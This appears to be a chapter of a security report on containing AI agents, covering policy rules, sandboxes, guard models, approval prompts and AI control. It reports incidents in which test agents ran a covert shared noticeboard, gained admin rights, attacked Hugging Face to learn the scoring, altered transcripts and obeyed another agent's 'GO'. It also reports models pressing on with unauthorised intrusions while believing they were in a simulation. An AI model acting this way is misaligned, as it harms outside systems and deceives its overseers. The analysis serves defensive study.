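Checkability is the problem of testing whether N and P agree once the conditions are fixed. An automatic judge still has to interpret ordinary language, so it will sometimes be wrong. Restricting how people may write policies might make its errors rare enough to tolerate. Formal rules can also be hard to analyze. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no algorithm can tell for every set of rules whether it will ever block anything. For simpler rules, such as spending caps, an algorithm exists.

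Synthesis means producing P from N with a known limit on how far the two can differ, and revising P as the task develops. Existing systems usually use a language model to write P and do not validate the result.

The policy is part of the trusted computing base, so if a model writes it, the security of the whole system depends on an output that is correct only with some probability, even if the monitor that enforces it is deterministic. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents a system of declarative rules for agents' tools, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Cryptography also has some probability of failing, but a well-studied mathematical assumption bounds that risk for every attacker with realistic resources. A language model has at best an error rate measured on some set of inputs, and an attacker can search for inputs outside that set.

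The danger depends largely on when the model writes the policy. If it writes the policy before reading any mail, as CaMeL's planner does with its program, a stranger can't influence the policy, and a person can review it. The model loses that protection if it revises the policy after reading the stranger's message.

### Three versions of one rule

Suppose the owner tells the email assistant, "Do not share sensitive data." Here are three formal rules that someone might write to express this:

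1. **Pattern rule:** the assistant may send a message only if no part of it has the format of an account number, an identity number or a password.
2. **Reader rule:** the assistant may send a message to r only if r is a permitted reader of every item that went into the message.
3. **Folder rule:** once the assistant has read anything in the folder "Private", it may send nothing for the rest of the task.

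A monitor can enforce all of them, given reliable labels for the reader rule. None of them matches what the owner meant.

| Rule | A harmful act it allows | A useful act it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Telling the owner's employer about the owner's illness | Sending a customer the account number for a payment |
| Reader | Sending a new price list to a bookkeeper who left for a competitor last week | Sending last year's invoices to a tax inspector who has asked for them |
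| Folder | Sending a stranger a confidential contract that is still in the inbox | Checking the private calendar and telling the dentist that Tuesday suits |

Enforcing all three rules together would stop more leaks, but it would still block every useful act in the table. The price list would also still reach the former bookkeeper, because it contains no account number and was never in the private folder. The owner can fix the labels by removing the bookkeeper, but must first notice that the bookkeeper's change of job means the price list should now be kept from them. No monitor on the mail system can detect this from the list itself.

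Another option is to leave the word "sensitive" in the rule and have a language model apply it. Ray's measurements suggest how often a model might err, although they concern a different judgement. Ray had 23 models distinguish the instructions for 97 legitimate tasks from those for 35 attacks, all taken from the AgentDojo benchmark, then set each model's threshold to limit the share of attacks it would miss. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks and blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. With a limit of 5%, the method blocked everything for every model, partly because half of 35 attacks is too small a sample for the method to certify a 5% rate, however good the judge.

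An attacker can also address the judge directly. When Ray added a short phrase claiming prior approval from an administrator, the miss rates of 8 of 11 models rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

### Rules that a model extracts

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured what goes wrong when a language model translates a real policy document into rules. In the paper's system, people first write a fixed list of conditions that code can evaluate, such as "the cabin is basic economy". A model then turns each sentence of the policy into candidate rules that use these conditions. Ordinary code checks the candidates, and a gate enforces those that pass, without calling a model.

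Of 79 candidate rules from an airline's customer-service policy, 37% had defects that would have made them malfunction, as did 13% of 53 from a retailer's policy. The sentence "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two that perform authentication. Other rules required the user's approval just to look up a flight, or tested a value that the tool does not take. The code could repair or reject these rules by comparing each one with the list of tools and their arguments, which requires no understanding of the policy.

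It could not detect a rule that worked but meant the wrong thing. A telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model's rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. This test is useful but detects only mistakes that show up in recorded behaviour.

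The researchers scored the agents against their own encoding of the policy. With the corrected rules, the share of consequential actions that broke the encoded policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. An imperfect translation can therefore be well worth having when the alternative is to put the policy in the prompt and trust the model to follow it.

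Yu and colleagues also tested the AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file. Progent, an earlier system, has a model write a policy for each request. Since the request didn't name the account, the generated policy couldn't specify which account to pay, and some payments to the attacker went through. The NOMOS gate instead enforced a standing rule that money may go only to people the user has named or paid before. Across the banking tasks, the rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of the real bill. In 8 of 288 test cases, the agent followed an attacker's instruction to pay but sent the money to somebody the user had paid before, which the rule allows.

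### Argument rules and recorded confirmations

If a rule about the contents of a call can't capture what the owner wants, a system can require evidence that the owner wanted that particular call. *The Same Zero* compared the two approaches experimentally. One defence checked the arguments of each tool call, such as whether the recipient was on an approved list. The other, a confirmation gate, allowed high-risk calls only if the platform had recorded a confirmation by the user. Text claiming that the user had confirmed had no effect on the gate.

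An adaptive attacker then had seven rounds to rewrite its text in each of 30 scenarios, using the reason for the previous refusal. Attacks that obeyed the argument rules succeeded in 6.7% of scenarios at first and in 30% by the end. In a separate three-round test, they succeeded in 20%. No attack succeeded against the confirmation gate in any round, although by the seventh the attacker had got the model to propose the harmful call in 83.3% of scenarios.

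The gate's zero result was almost certain in advance because the attacker could not write to the platform's record. The experiment shows that the gate worked as designed, but it did not test whether a real user might confirm a harmful request. All 20 legitimate tasks also succeeded, so the confirmations they needed must already have been on record. In real use, the owner would have to supply them.

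The study is also small, and its author built both the scenarios and the defences. Most tests used DeepSeek's chat model, with Llama 3.1 8B as a check on the initial attacks. On AgentDojo, combining the two defences reduced successful attacks on banking tasks from 4.3% to 0.5%, but brought no significant improvement in the other three groups of tasks. All three banking attacks that got through changed the user's password, which the code missed because it checked recipients and a password change has none.

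One banking task shows the limit of such lists. The user asks the agent to start paying rent to a new landlord, whose account number is deliberately identical to the attacker's in the benchmark. *The Same Zero* observes that approving the number lets through every attack that uses it, while leaving it off the list prevents the agent from paying the rent. For the travel tasks, the paper tested a rule that allowed only recipients and bookings the user's request mentioned by name. This stopped the harmful tool calls, but only 3 of the 20 legitimate requests named what the task required, and the agent completed 66.6% of tasks, compared with 76.4% with no defence.

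A recorded confirmation lets the monitor check whether the owner approved this call, so it can enforce the rule exactly. But this moves the decision about what the owner wants from the rule to a person at a screen, whose weaknesses as a safeguard are a separate problem.

### Proving AI systems safe in the world

Some researchers hope to extend proof from programs to their effects. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that this is the only way to control AI systems much more capable than people, because even such a system cannot make a false theorem true. They proposed that computers should run only code that comes with a proof of its safety. Powerful AI could search for the proofs, and small programs that people can trust would check them. Schneider discussed an early version of this idea, proof-carrying code, in 2000. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because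 the checker may refuse any code that arrives without a proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), set out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or at least a bound on the risk, that people can check. With a world model M, a specification S and an AI system π, the verifier might show that

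Pr(π violates S in M) ≤ ε

For the bill-paying assistant, M would have to cover how suppliers issue invoices, how often they change banks and how forgers imitate them. S would have to define a legitimate debt.

The inequality holds inside M. No proof can show that M includes everything that matters, because that is a claim about the world, not about symbols. Verified kernels already have this problem on a small scale, as the leaks through the cache showed. Writing the specification S raises the translation problem again in its hardest form, because S must define "harm" instead of "sensitive data". Even an excellent verifier could prove that a plan satisfies S when S leaves out the harm people care about most.

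Supporters have several replies. Engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and use safety margins to allow for errors. A world model can likewise allow for a range of outcomes where the true one is uncertain. It need not cover the whole world if the AI has a narrow job, such as balancing a power grid. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a simple backup controller when they diverge. People can also inspect and criticize an explicit model and specification, which is hard to do with the goals inside a neural network.

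These replies are strong for physical systems with well-understood dynamics and measurable limits, but weaker when the danger comes from people who adapt. A forger will look for the kind of invoice that M treats as impossible, whereas the wind on a bridge doesn't depend on which load case the designers forgot. A backup controller also helps little if the first observable sign of trouble is that the money has gone.

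Progress since 2024 has been uneven. ARIA, a British government research agency, funded Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. AI has done very well at the proof-writing part of the plan, as its work on xv6 and 123 software libraries shows. But those proofs are about code, where the world model is a description of a processor. Ray counts many recent guardrails for agents as instances of guaranteed safe AI, but notes that they report measured violation rates. These guardrails check proposed actions against a policy, mostly without modelling what happens afterwards.

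A specification that needs very little world model may be better for the bill-paying assistant. The rule "Payments to new accounts never exceed £200 a month" requires only a correct record of past payments and a gate that every payment must pass through. Developers could use current methods to verify that the system follows this rule. A forger could still steal £200 a month, and the owner would have to approve any larger bill from a new supplier.

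## Sandboxes for AI agents

The £200 limit protects the owner only if every payment passes through the gate. An agent that can write and run its own programs may find another way to pay, so it must run inside a sandbox that blocks any other route. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the early 1970s, when the untrusted program was a service that a customer rented.

### The confinement problem

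*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a program someone else wrote. The operating system can stop the program from reading anything the customer has not handed over, but the program may still return wrong results or pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and wanted a solution that would hold for any program, however hostile.

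Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. In a storage channel, the program writes something an outsider can read, such as a file. A legitimate channel is one the program has to use, such as the bill for its services, which goes to the program's owner. The program could encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount. A covert channel is something nobody meant to carry information. For example, the program can alternate between heavy and light use of the machine while an accomplice measures how fast it responds.

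Some things that can store data are hard to recognise as storage. Suppose a file lock stops programs from opening a file that another program already has open. The confined program can open the file to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, and a cooperating program can read the bit by trying to open the same file. Two more files can synchronise the programs so that they can exchange a stream of bits. The lock works as its designers intended throughout. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that a covert channel is usually a side effect of trusted software functioning properly.

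A confined program that may not call any other program cannot leak, but it can do very little, since even reading a disk involves the operating system. Lampson therefore proposed a weaker rule, transitivity, under which a confined program may call another program only if that program is trusted not to leak or is itself confined.

For the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson's rule is masking: the caller determines everything the program puts into them. The vendor can publish a price formula so the customer can calculate the bill. The operating system can slow the program down or add pointless disk accesses until its load matches what the caller specified. This may take a lot of computing resources, and a customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer just to limit the number of bits that escape.

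### Containers and virtual machines

Most agents today run in containers or virtual machines. A container is a group of ordinary processes whose access the kernel limits to selected files, processes and network connections. All the containers on a computer share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor gives each virtual machine a portion of the physical memory, and the processor checks every access against tables that the hypervisor controls. If the guest, the software inside the virtual machine, tries to run a sensitive instruction, the processor hands control to the hypervisor. Other software imitates the disk, the network card and the screen. A program that takes over the guest's kernel needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or the imitated devices, to get out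 of the virtual machine.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test of this barrier. An engineer at the security company asked an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a standard Linux virtual machine and read a file on the host computer. The paper reports three escapes, although the first attempt crashed the host before the agent could read the file. That attempt used a recently published flaw in the host's kernel.

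The engineer installed the available updates, but the agent escaped through flaws whose fixes had not reached that version of Linux, partly because nobody had marked one of them as a security problem. The engineer then rebuilt the virtualisation software from the latest source code with only the features the test needed. The agent worked for about twelve hours, abandoned several failed approaches, and then combined four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

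It did not escape from Firecracker, a virtualisation program whose designers kept it small for security, but it again crashed the host through kernel flaws that already had fixes. Trail of Bits acknowledges that it might have escaped with more time.

This was one engineer's computer, running an old version of Linux with the protections against processor flaws switched off. The agent also started on the host, outside the virtual machine, because its attempts were likely to crash the virtual machine. The engineer relied on checking afterwards that it had not cheated. Still, the last escape succeeded against the newest versions of the programs that imitate the virtual machine's devices and network, although it also needed a flaw in the host's older kernel that newer kernels no longer had.

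Schneier (2026) writes in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that "It won't work", which seems right for ordinary virtual machines. But every escape in the test broke a rule that the software was supposed to enforce, so these were failures of mechanism, which better mechanisms can reduce. The result with Firecracker fits Anderson's old requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse. A reader commenting on Schneier's post quotes a maintainer of the larger program as saying that one of the flawed features was needed only for Windows XP and 2003.

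### Guillotine

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) proposed a hypervisor for AI models that might threaten humanity. The attacker in their threat model is the AI, after training, while it answers requests. It may escape by accident or try to escape on purpose, and it may study the sandbox for weaknesses. The designers also want to stop it from improving itself without limit.

An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores with its guests, and each leaves traces in the caches that the other can detect by timing. Guillotine runs the model on some cores and the hypervisor on others. The model's cores are not wired to the hypervisor's memory, so no code running on them can read it. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model, inspect and change its memory, clear its caches and switch it off. They also prevent the model from creating new executable code, a stricter version of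 the rule that memory may be writable or executable but never both.

The model can reach a disk, a network or a graphics processor only through a port, which is a capability for one device. The hypervisor examines each request and carries it out for the model. Mickens and colleagues recommend formally verifying the hypervisor software. A Guillotine hypervisor identifies itself to every computer it contacts and refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, so that models can't work together to improve one another.

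If these barriers fail, operators can use physical ones. The design has six levels of isolation, ranging from normal operation to cutting cables to destroying the data centre by fire or flood. Any three of the seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but five must agree to relax it, in case the model has manipulated some of them. The hardware is meant to show signs of tampering because a model might persuade a technician to alter it.

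These measures address persuasion without anyone having to analyse what the model says. Requiring votes from five of the seven administrators helps most if they form their opinions separately. If all seven read the same misleading report from the model, fooling five may be little harder than fooling one.

Guillotine relies on a "black-box misbehavior detector" for ordinary outputs. The hypervisor records everything that passes through the ports and sends it to the detector, which decides whether the model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues suggest several options for the detector, including filters on inputs and outputs and methods that alter the model's internal activity, but do not choose one. They count the detector as part of the trusted computing base. The hypervisor can therefore guarantee that the model's network connection ends when the detector raises an alarm, but it cannot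 guarantee that the detector will raise an alarm when the model tells a persuasive lie.

### A package service as a noticeboard

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find the limit of their abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in a container with no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use JFrog's Artifactory, a package service that ran inside OpenAI's network and could fetch packages from the internet.

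In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the noticeboard back to May. An agent in a training run was missing a file and left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had it to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. They used login details that OpenAI had given all of them for installing packages, so they did not have to exploit any flaw.

In early July the agents' activity overloaded the service. OpenAI's security staff found that agents had also gained administrator rights in it. The staff rebuilt the service, revoked the shared login details and closed the flaw they had found. This unintentionally erased the noticeboard. By 8 July the agents had a new one, where they wrote messages as directory names.

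Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible by mistake. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the noticeboard.

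The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but believed the scoring program would also check how they got those answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't make that check, so the attack would not have improved their scores.

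Two different failures made this possible, one of which was a set of software flaws. Agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which was supposed to fetch packages, and used it to reach the wider internet. There they found login details that Hugging Face's users had exposed, exploited further flaws in the company's systems, and ran their own code on 41 of its production server processes. Agents later used a published kernel flaw to escape a container at OpenAI. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that "containers don't contain".

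Better engineering can remove such flaws. Willison (2026) cites the release notes for a repaired version of Artifactory, which list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. An attempt to prove that the old code sent requests only to approved package sources would have failed and exposed the problem.

The noticeboard was a different kind of failure. A package service records what one user has fetched so that it can serve the next user faster. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents could create the directories with only the permissions needed to install packages, and that the service was not designed to keep its users apart. A proof that the code meets its specification could have succeeded even while the agents were using the noticeboard, because letting one user see a name that another has created is consistent with the purpose of a package service.

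To detect the noticeboard in advance, someone would have had to state the further policy that nothing one agent does may change what another agent observes. This policy is called noninterference, and stating it for seL4 exposed the channel through deleted objects. OpenAI wanted the test environment as a whole to keep its agents isolated from one another, but the service they all shared did not enforce that isolation.

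In Lampson's terms, the noticeboard was a storage channel. The arrangement broke his rule of transitivity because the confined agents could call a program that was neither confined nor fit to be trusted with keeping them apart. In early July, OpenAI closed the flaw and withdrew the shared login, but this did not prevent a new noticeboard, which shows why the two failures need different remedies. After discovering the break-in, OpenAI removed Artifactory from these sandboxes and required virtual machines instead of containers. Giving each agent its own read-only copy of the packages would also have removed this channel, whatever the agents wanted to write.

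The messages could also do harm through their meaning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority to. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents read the noticeboard and refused to take part. An agent's judgement might or might not withstand such a message, but closing the channel would have prevented the message from reaching it.

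### Real systems in a simulated exercise

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases from 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models reached those systems without escaping a sandbox.

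Anthropic had found the first three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and it named the company Irregular as the partner whose test environment was involved. TechSpot reports that the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but the company had the same name as the fictional one, and the model assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was using a complete replica. When it later realised its mistake, it stopped, though in most reruns from similar points it carried on.

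Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database using login details leaked by one of them. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

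The kernel, the container and the network worked correctly, since they carried traffic that their configuration allowed. The policy layer failed first, because people intended "no internet access" but wrote it in the prompt without making sure that the network enforced it. That statement could not block a connection, and in these tests it may have done harm by giving the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. The instructions also never listed the systems that the models were allowed to attack.

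Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This supports the weak thesis, because a machine can block all packets from leaving a network regardless of what a model believes. But Anthropic also withdrew its initial view that the incidents were mostly operational failures. It now also blames the models for interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue and for acting recklessly to finish a task.

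Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a related case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so correct isolation would not have helped. A network rule can limit which destinations a model may reach, but what the model does there depends on its own judgement.

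### Incomplete or impossible

Some people conclude that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently capable agent. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects this objection. On its reading, OpenAI blocked direct connections but left an indirect one through the package service, so mediation was incomplete. The shared storage violated secure information flow, and the service gave agents much broader access than installing packages required. These are failures to apply known principles, and they do not show that the principles fail when applied throughout. The paper adds that removing a permission from a formal policy never allows something that was forbidden before, provided the monitor works and its rules keep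 their meaning.

This explains the noticeboard better, but an unmediated path is easier to find after agents have used it. Lampson faced the same difficulty. To block every channel, the designer must first list them all, and Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to do this for a system of even moderate complexity. A proof of noninterference makes the list unnecessary for the parts of the machine that its model includes. That makes it very valuable for a small kernel, but nobody has such a proof for a package service, a cloud platform and everything connected to them.

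Designers can instead remove features and services from the sandbox. The agent that escaped from the larger virtualisation program failed against the smaller one, and agents cannot leave notes in a service that they cannot reach. But these removals also make the sandbox less useful. Trail of Bits notes that people want to see an agent's screen, move files in and out, and give it some network access. OpenAI had provided Artifactory for the same reason.

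### The output as a channel

Even a sandbox with no flaws or forgotten paths has to let the result out, or running the agent would be pointless. In Lampson's example, the bill carried information to the program's owner. With an AI system, the most important output is the one the customer receives, because the customer will act on it.

Masking does not work for this output. A customer can calculate a bill in advance, but an owner who could determine in advance what the summary should say would not need the assistant. The owner can only restrict the choice. If an agent may give one of k possible answers, each answer carries at most

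log₂ k bits

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, while a 100-word summary drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can carry about 1,300. A narrow channel therefore makes it harder to smuggle out the contents of a mailbox or to make a detailed case for something harmful. But it does not limit what the answer can cause, because one false bit may be enough, as with the travel refund.

Lampson took some comfort from the fact that wrong results leave the customer with evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves none. That is true of a program that adds up a payroll incorrectly, but less true of a summary that omits the bank's fraud warning, or of code written inside a sandbox. Once somebody copies the code out and runs it, it has that person's authority and the sandbox no longer restricts it.

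*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, an online forum post, defends strict boxing by focusing on the AI's inputs. It builds on an argument by David Dalrymple, known online as davidad. The sandbox gives the AI no clock, network or source of randomness, so its computation is deterministic and its output depends only on the program and the data that people supply. Occasional hardware errors can still occur, but the post argues that they are random and therefore give the AI no information.

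The data must also reveal nothing dangerous. Dalrymple's test is whether the data would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds built the AI and atoms followed different laws. Games of Go that a program plays against itself pass this test. A system trained only on these games could not learn virology and would know nothing about people that it could use to manipulate them.

The argument is strong for a Go program or something similar. However, hardware errors can depend on temperature or on what neighbouring programs do, and the sandbox's own software may have flaws, so the claim that side channels have zero probability of informing the AI is too strong. More importantly, the argument's conditions exclude almost every agent people use. A language model has already learned from human writing about persuasion, banks and virtual machines. The email assistant must also read mail,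 which is full of information about the outside world and may contain a stranger's instructions.

Boxing is more practical when a machine can check the output. Suppose people write a mathematical statement and ask a boxed AI to prove it. The proof goes to a small checker inside the sandbox, and only the checker's verdict comes out. The AI can withhold a proof, but it can't get a "yes" for a statement that doesn't follow from the axioms, and nobody has to read what it writes. No checker can verify a summary of the day's mail this way, so the owner has to decide whether to believe it.

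## Guard models, human approval and AI control

When no mechanism can determine whether an action is what the owner wants, a person or another model has to judge. A person usually does this through an approval prompt, which pauses the agent before an action until the person approves or rejects it. A guard model is a second model that checks the first model's inputs or outputs and can block them.

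### What the guard and the person are shown

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one filter checks the user's prompt before it reaches the main model and another checks the response before it reaches the user. Neither filter has access to the main model's internals. For an agent, checking actions makes more sense, because blocking a harmful action prevents the harm even if an attacker's text has already misled the model.

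Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a guard. Claude Code does not send file reads or edits to the user's project to the guard, since reading changes nothing and version control can undo the edits. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the guard, a language model that receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and a set of rules about what to block. The guard first gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If the answer is yes, it processes the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final.

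The guard has to determine what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. For example, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" listed the branches on a shared server and tried to delete them. The guard should block this, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

An approval prompt often gives the person very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show a command rather than its effects on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. However, the person may know things that no guard receives, such as that the bookkeeper left for a competitor last week.

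### A judge that reads the attacker's text

A guard model also processes instructions and data as one stream of tokens, so text that manipulates the agent may also work on the guard. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls such guards "unpredictably probabilistic" reference monitors. Anderson's reference monitor, by contrast, looked up each request in a table, so the wording of a request could not change the result. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says that filters that sort inputs into malicious and ordinary ones usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising such an attack is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

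Anthropic reduced this exposure by withholding some text from the guard. The guard doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue persuasively for a bad action, or the results of tool calls, because most hostile text arrives in them. If the email assistant had such a guard, it would receive the owner's request for a summary and the proposed call to forward the invoices. Forwarding invoices isn't part of summarising, so the guard could block the call without reading the stranger's message.

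But a guard that can't read the mail also lacks evidence it needs. When the owner asks the assistant to pay the printing firm's invoice, the guard receives only this request and a proposed payment to some account number. It can't determine whether the assistant took the number from the firm's invoice, took it from a forged one, or made it up. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, giving the example of an agent acting on a job number the user never mentioned, and accepts it in exchange for resistance to injection. A guard that read the mail could check where the number came from, but it would then be reading text that the forger may have written.

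Still, a model that falls for injected instructions can be good at spotting them. *PromptArmor* (2025) used ordinary language models to find and remove injected instructions before the agent read the material. Without a defence, attacks on an agent built on GPT-4.1 succeeded 55% of the time, but a model with this weakness could accurately detect and remove the injections when suitably prompted. Even the much older GPT-3.5 was effective. Presumably it is easier to recognise a planted instruction when asked to look for one than to ignore it while doing something else. However, simple prompts did not work, and the tests used AgentDojo, where good scores are weak evidence of a guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that combining models can improve protection, but notes that attacks can get past both a model and its guard at once.

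### How much recent guards help

Anthropic tested an early version of its guard on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Error | First answer only | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from its staff's sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

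The second answer greatly reduces the guard's false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined among the 52 real cases, the guard correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the guard treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried different prompts to fix this, but each did more harm than good.

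Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on an improved version of the guard. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, added artificial attacks to records of real coding sessions. The guard missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. The improvement is more convincing because Anthropic never had access to some of the attacks.

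In another test, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the guard on. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. A guard made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so none of these figures show how well a guard resists an attacker who adapts to it.

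### How people use approval prompts

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most prompts concern safe commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they seem to pay attention when there is something substantial to read.

A controlled study gives more direct evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the guard blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the guard's rate stayed the same.

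The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so people may do better when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the guard the default. Its data from real use showed a similar pattern, though. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the guard. These users had chosen their own settings, however, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

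Many people stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that users' review of the agent's actions played a part in 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working.

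A user who approves everything would confirm the forged invoice too, so the confirmation gate described earlier would let the payment through.

Better approval prompts might help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) organises permissions around everyday consequences, such as spending, sending and deleting, which people can judge more easily than shell commands. But even when users understand a permission request, refusing it may not convey what they objected to. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that after a refusal, agents are designed to look for another way to finish the task. This is useful if the user objected to a particular command, but feels like overreach if they objected to its purpose.

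### What AI control needs from the substrate

The attacks discussed so far come mostly from outsiders whose text misleads the agent. AI control covers measures meant to keep an AI system's effects acceptable even if the system itself has harmful aims. The seL4 theorems still hold in this case, because they already assume that every program outside the kernel is malicious. A guard's task becomes harder, however, because the suspected model produces much of what the guard reads.

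Monitoring is a central part of control. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automatic safeguards or human review. It adds that many of the techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well. All such monitoring depends on things the substrate can provide.

| What control needs | What the substrate can guarantee | What somebody still has to judge |
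|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | Every action passes through a check before it takes effect | Whether this action is harmful |
| Records that cannot be altered | The agent cannot change or delete an entry | What the recorded actions amount to |
| Limits on damage | Spending, for example, stays below a fixed total | Which spending below the total is legitimate |
| A reliable way to stop | The agent loses its processor and network access, whatever it does | When to stop it |

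Real systems have often lacked even these safeguards. OpenAI's monitor for its models' written reasoning was not running during the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so an attacker who takes control of that code may also be able to disable the permission checks.

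Records need protection because agents may have a reason to change them. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that investigators of the Hugging Face attack found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. On seL4, an owner could give write permission for the log only to a separate program that records each request. The integrity theorem would then guarantee that the agent could not change an entry directly, whatever instructions it ran.

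A stop button must work without the agent's cooperation. It must also stop whatever the agent has started elsewhere, such as a scheduled job or a program on another machine, which is harder than switching off one process. Engineers can build and test such a mechanism, and prove parts of it correct. But even a mechanism that works perfectly may go unused when the agent pays a forged invoice within its spending limit, because nothing in the substrate represents the payment as harmful.

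### A fallible guard with a hard limit

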